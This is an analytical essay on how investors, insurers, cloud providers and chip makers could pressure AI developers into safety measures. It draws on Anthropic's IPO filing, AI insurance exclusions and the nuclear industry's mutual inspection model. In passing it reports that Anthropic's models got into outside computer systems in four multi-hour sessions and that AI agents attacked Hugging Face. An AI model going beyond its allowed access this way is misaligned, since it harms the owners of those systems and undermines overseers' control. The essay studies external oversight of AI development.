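A developer that refuses to sign an agreement still needs money, insurance and chips, often from companies that also supply its rivals. Those suppliers could make safety a condition of doing business without waiting for a law. How likely they are to do so depends on what each can withhold, what it would need to know, whether it would gain from applying pressure, and how it has behaved so far.

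### What investors can ask for

Investors have the most power before they hand over their money, and OpenAI's investors have used that power. One funding term would have turned $6.6 billion into debt. In 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, also reserved the right to halve a planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. Both terms pushed OpenAI towards a more conventional for-profit structure. There seems to be no public case of investors making a frontier developer's funding depend on a slower pace.

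A lender could try charging Northfield an extra percentage point on a $20 billion loan in any year when Northfield fails an outside safety audit. The penalty would be $200 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, as thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so a penalty of that size would equal about a day of its sales. Anthropic also doesn't need new money soon. By the end of June, before its stock market listing, it had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

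Anthropic has already signed contracts that give it reason to keep growing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. That averages $11 billion a year, or about $1.3 billion every six weeks, and Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the computers. During a training delay, it can use some of the computers to serve customers. But according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company has warned that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of defaulting on its financing agreements.

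Shareholders have little power over Anthropic through voting. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect most of the directors. A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Jarvis (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, notes the filing's warning that voting shareholders may find it hard to replace directors. This protects directors from shareholder pressure either to speed up or to slow down. thezvi adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

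Shareholders can also propose resolutions, which are usually only advisory. In 2024 a proposal asking Apple to report on its use of AI won about 37% of the vote. A proposal to Meta on AI misinformation won about 17%, although Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 61% of the votes. Under the rules in force at the start of 2026, someone who bought Anthropic shares at the listing would have to hold $25,000 worth for a year before submitting a proposal.

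Shareholders could also sue. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations, and Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of AI. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed company sue to enforce the directors' duty to weigh the company's stated purpose against profit if together they own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. But courts seldom second-guess how directors balance the two, and a shareholder could just as easily sue because a delay had cost too much.

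Large index funds have the best financial reason to want restraint because they own shares in most listed developers and their suppliers. A fund gains little if Anthropic takes customers from Google, but would lose heavily if an accident at either company damaged the whole industry. Anthropic has told investors that a serious incident at any developer could cause a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026).

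Funds that pressed several rival developers to slow down could face an antitrust suit themselves. In 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the firms had used their shares in competing coal companies to reduce output. In August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Companies must disclose the main risks to investors before they sell shares to the public. KSAT reports that Anthropic devoted 93 of its filing's 335 pages to these risks, while SpaceX's earlier filing devoted 38 of more than 250. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings, told CBS News that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*), so the length alone doesn't show unusual frankness. Warnings also help protect a company if shareholders sue later.

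Statements about what has already happened are more informative. In the October filing, Anthropic disclosed that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Five weeks later, Amodei publicly presented the delay as a safety measure. Anthropic told investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The filing also covers four cases in which Anthropic's models got into outside computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. NDTV's report calls these cases previously undisclosed, but Anthropic had announced four break-ins by September, so the filing may describe the same ones in more detail.

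The filing gives less reason to expect a slowdown. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but regards the rest of pacing as something the whole industry must do. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models help to build their successors. Investors have therefore bought shares in a company whose plan depends on a process that its chief executive, Amodei, wants Congress to slow. *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the prospectus's warning that the directors' wider duties may conflict with the company's financial performance.

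Now that Anthropic is listed, it must report every quarter and disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Rivals can read these reports for free, which helps a little with verification. But a near miss that causes no financial loss may not be material, even if it alarms safety researchers. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues for a second prospectus covering the risks to everyone else.

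OpenAI has published no equivalent. It submitted a draft confidentially in June, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). In September, *OpenAI Won't Go Public This Year Amid Rising Fears About AI* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Altman had paused its plan to go public. A company can keep such a draft confidential until 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. By staying private, OpenAI avoided some pressure from the stock market, but outsiders did not get disclosures that carry legal penalties if they are false.

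### How insurance could set a standard

An insurer can refuse to cover a developer, charge it more, exclude certain losses or require an audit. Refusal can hurt even a rich company, because business customers often require suppliers to carry insurance and few people want to serve as directors without it. Insurers can also get information that rivals can't, because a company that conceals past incidents on its application may have a later claim refused.

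Cyber insurance shows how pressure from insurers can work. Around 2021, after a wave of ransomware attacks, many insurers stopped covering companies that didn't require a second proof of identity at login. Companies that had ignored security experts' advice for years quickly adopted the practice.

But the savings have to be large enough to affect a developer's decisions. Suppose Northfield wants $500 million of cover and its insurer puts the chance of a full claim at 2% a year, for an expected annual cost of $10 million. If an audit halves that chance, the insurer can cut the annual premium by about $5 million. That is a good reason to accept an audit, but not to delay a model that would bring in billions.

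### Why insurers avoid the largest losses

Insurers normally estimate risks from past claims, and there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. ChatGPT had been public for four years by the end of November 2026. Even at a 50% chance of catastrophe each year, there would have been about a 6% chance of getting through those four years without one.

AI losses can also hit many customers at once. An insurer that covers 100 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it has only about a 0.3% chance of paying more than $40 million. If all 100 companies use the same model and one fault would hit them all, the expected payout is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in the year the fault appears.

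The damage could also exceed what a developer owns, so victims could not collect all of it. Insurers limit how much they will pay, but this weakens the incentive to prevent the worst disasters. With a $1 billion limit, an accident that does $2 billion of damage costs the insurer the same as one that does $2 trillion. The premium therefore reflects how likely an accident is to reach the limit, but not how far the damage might exceed it.

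Anthropic concedes in its IPO filing that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance has already fallen short of covering a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that insuring its directors is getting more expensive. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though another source put the figure much lower.

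### The exclusions and policies on sale

So far insurers have mostly tried to limit their own exposure to AI claims. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, made available optional exclusions for generative AI. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a count cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing only lets an insurer use the wording, and the article describes the rollout as limited.

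An insurance exclusion leaves a company uninsured, which doesn't necessarily make it more careful. Exclusions could help indirectly if customers who lose their cover start asking developers for proof of safety.

Other insurers sell policies designed for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. A California start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and regular outside tests. Of the products on sale, this comes closest to an insurer setting rules for AI, but it applies mainly to the companies that build and use agents, not to the training of frontier models.

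These policies may not cover the incidents that worry developers most. Bloomberg Law notes that some apply only to a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't serving any declared purpose, and outside investigators took days to work out why they did it. Insurers also haven't agreed on a definition of AI, so a company can be left uncovered if its general policy excludes AI and its AI policy defines the term differently.

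### How nuclear operators inspect and insure one another

American nuclear operators faced a similar problem after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, when one badly run plant put the whole industry's future at risk. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects each plant about every two years. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other operators, spend weeks watching people work, and the institute then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but has shared them with the industry's chief executives, so a bad grade is embarrassing in front of the peers who best understand it.

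A bad grade can also raise an operator's insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators own jointly, insures their plants against damage. It requires operators to belong to the institute and considers their grades when it sets premiums. If its losses are large enough, it can bill operators for up to ten times their yearly premium, so a careless plant is a direct financial risk to every other owner.

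Federal law does something similar for harm to the public. After a serious accident anywhere in the country, each reactor's owner can owe up to about $166 million. These payments and a first layer of ordinary insurance make roughly $16 billion available. That may still be far too little, since the Japanese government's estimates of the cost of Fukushima are roughly ten times as high.

The institute can also pressure a company's leadership. In 1987 regulators closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. In January 1988 the institute's president sent the plant's owner a harsh letter blaming senior management, and the company's two top executives soon left.

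Across the industry, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Government regulation became stricter over the same period, so the institute was not responsible for the whole decline. It has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, damage that neither the institute's inspectors nor the government's had noticed.

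AI developers could copy the mutual insurer. If six of them each agreed to pay up to $10 billion after an accident at any one of them, up to $60 billion would be available. This is much less than the damage Amodei fears from a botnet, but because each company could lose $10 billion over an accident at another, it would have a reason to care how the other five train their models and to let inspectors in.

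The threat of losing mutual insurance would put less pressure on AI developers than it does on nuclear operators. Nuclear operators must carry more than $1 billion of property insurance to keep their licences, so losing cover could close a plant. No law requires AI developers to insure their training runs, so a developer that dislikes an inspector's conditions can go without cover and pay for its own losses. The threat would therefore carry weight only if the law required developers to have insurance or their customers insisted on it.

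### What a cloud company could see and stop

Cloud companies can respond faster than insurers. A provider can spot a large training run from its own usage records, without reading the customer's data. It could then control such runs in four steps:

1. A customer that orders a cluster above a set size states who will use it and for what, and declares any capacity it is renting elsewhere for the same run.
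2. Before the training starts, an outside evaluator signs a statement, called an attestation, that the customer has done the required safety tests.
3. The provider compares its usage records with the declaration.
4. If the attestation lapses or the records don't match, the provider suspends the training cluster.

The first step includes a declaration because a developer could otherwise split a training run between two providers. If a provider suspends a run, the developer can resume from the last saved copy of the model, which limits the damage. The contract should let the provider stop training without cutting off the developer's customers, because a penalty that did both would be too harsh for anyone to dare use.

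Compute providers have cut customers off. Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and Parler was offline for around a month. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians, after checking its own business records and not the customer's files. Both companies acted after public criticism. No provider is known to have stopped a frontier training run because it was unsafe.

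In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order directing developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The order also led to a proposal that American cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Chip makers have less control over chips they have already sold. Nvidia could ask for an attestation before it ships a large order, or hold back replacements and software updates, but a developer can keep training on the chips it has. A chip that needed a renewable digital licence could be disabled later by not renewing the licence. Nvidia rejected remote "kill switches" in 2025, arguing that hackers could exploit them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures advanced chips for Nvidia, Google and others, has an even wider reach but knows much less about who ends up using the chips.

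### Suppliers that are also rivals

Most of the companies that could exert this pressure have a stake in the result:

| Supplier | What it sells | Investment in developers | Its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion of computing to Anthropic | Non-voting shares in Anthropic | Nova |
| Google | $111 billion of computing to Anthropic | Non-voting shares in Anthropic | Gemini |
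| Microsoft | $31 billion of computing to Anthropic; computing to OpenAI | About 27% of OpenAI after its 2025 restructuring; agreed to invest in Anthropic | MAI |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion of computing to Anthropic | None known | Grok |
| Nvidia | Chips to most developers | Has invested in OpenAI; agreed to invest in Anthropic | Nemotron |

Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month under the SpaceXAI deal once it has all the capacity, according to Hindustan Times, up from the $1.25 billion a month that SpaceX reported earlier. SpaceX and Microsoft are also widely believed to be the two clients that provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

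A compute supplier that owns shares in a developer loses money if it stops the developer's training, while one that competes with the developer might stop it too readily. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic has warned investors that cloud companies could favour their own models in pricing or access to computing power. A safety rule would give them a pretext for doing so. An outside evaluator should therefore decide whether a developer meets the safety standard, and the supplier should only act on the result.

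Compute contracts give providers more reason to tolerate a customer's pause than to order one. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft money whether or not it uses their compute, so they lose little if it decides to slow down. But a provider that suspends service itself probably can't charge for the lost time.

### Speed, reach and independence

| Group | How fast it can act | Whom it can reach | Independence |
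|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Within weeks during a funding round; otherwise at yearly meetings | Developers that need money and whose founders don't control the votes | Low, though index funds lose from accidents at any developer |
| Insurers | Usually at yearly renewal | Developers that need cover | Fairly high, since they rarely care who wins |
| Cloud companies | Within hours or days | Developers that rent their computers | Very low |
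| Chip makers | Months, through new orders | Nearly all developers | Low, since faster growth sells more chips |

Of these groups, only cloud companies can act fast enough to stop a dangerous training run, but Google, Meta and SpaceXAI own large data centres, so a cloud provider can't easily cut them off. The pressure would fall mainly on Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent much of their computing power and are already the two most vocal supporters of pacing. If only those two had to wait, developers outside the agreement would gain on them.

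The groups could make up for some of one another's weaknesses. An insurer with no stake in the race could decide what a safe training run requires, and a cloud company could ask for the insurer's certificate before it delivers a large cluster. The insurer would need inspectors as good as the nuclear institute's, since a certificate based on a questionnaire would be weak evidence of safety.

Each supplier would have to adopt the condition on its own. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to refuse Osprey, a court could treat this as a group boycott, and their own competing models would make the safety explanation harder to believe. American insurers have a partial exemption from federal antitrust law, but it doesn't cover boycotts. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), the Supreme Court let states pursue claims that insurers had used a boycott to force competitors to restrict their liability cover,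 including for pollution. A law requiring the certificate for every large cluster, including those that developers own, would remove the need for an agreement among suppliers and also reach Google, Meta and SpaceXAI.
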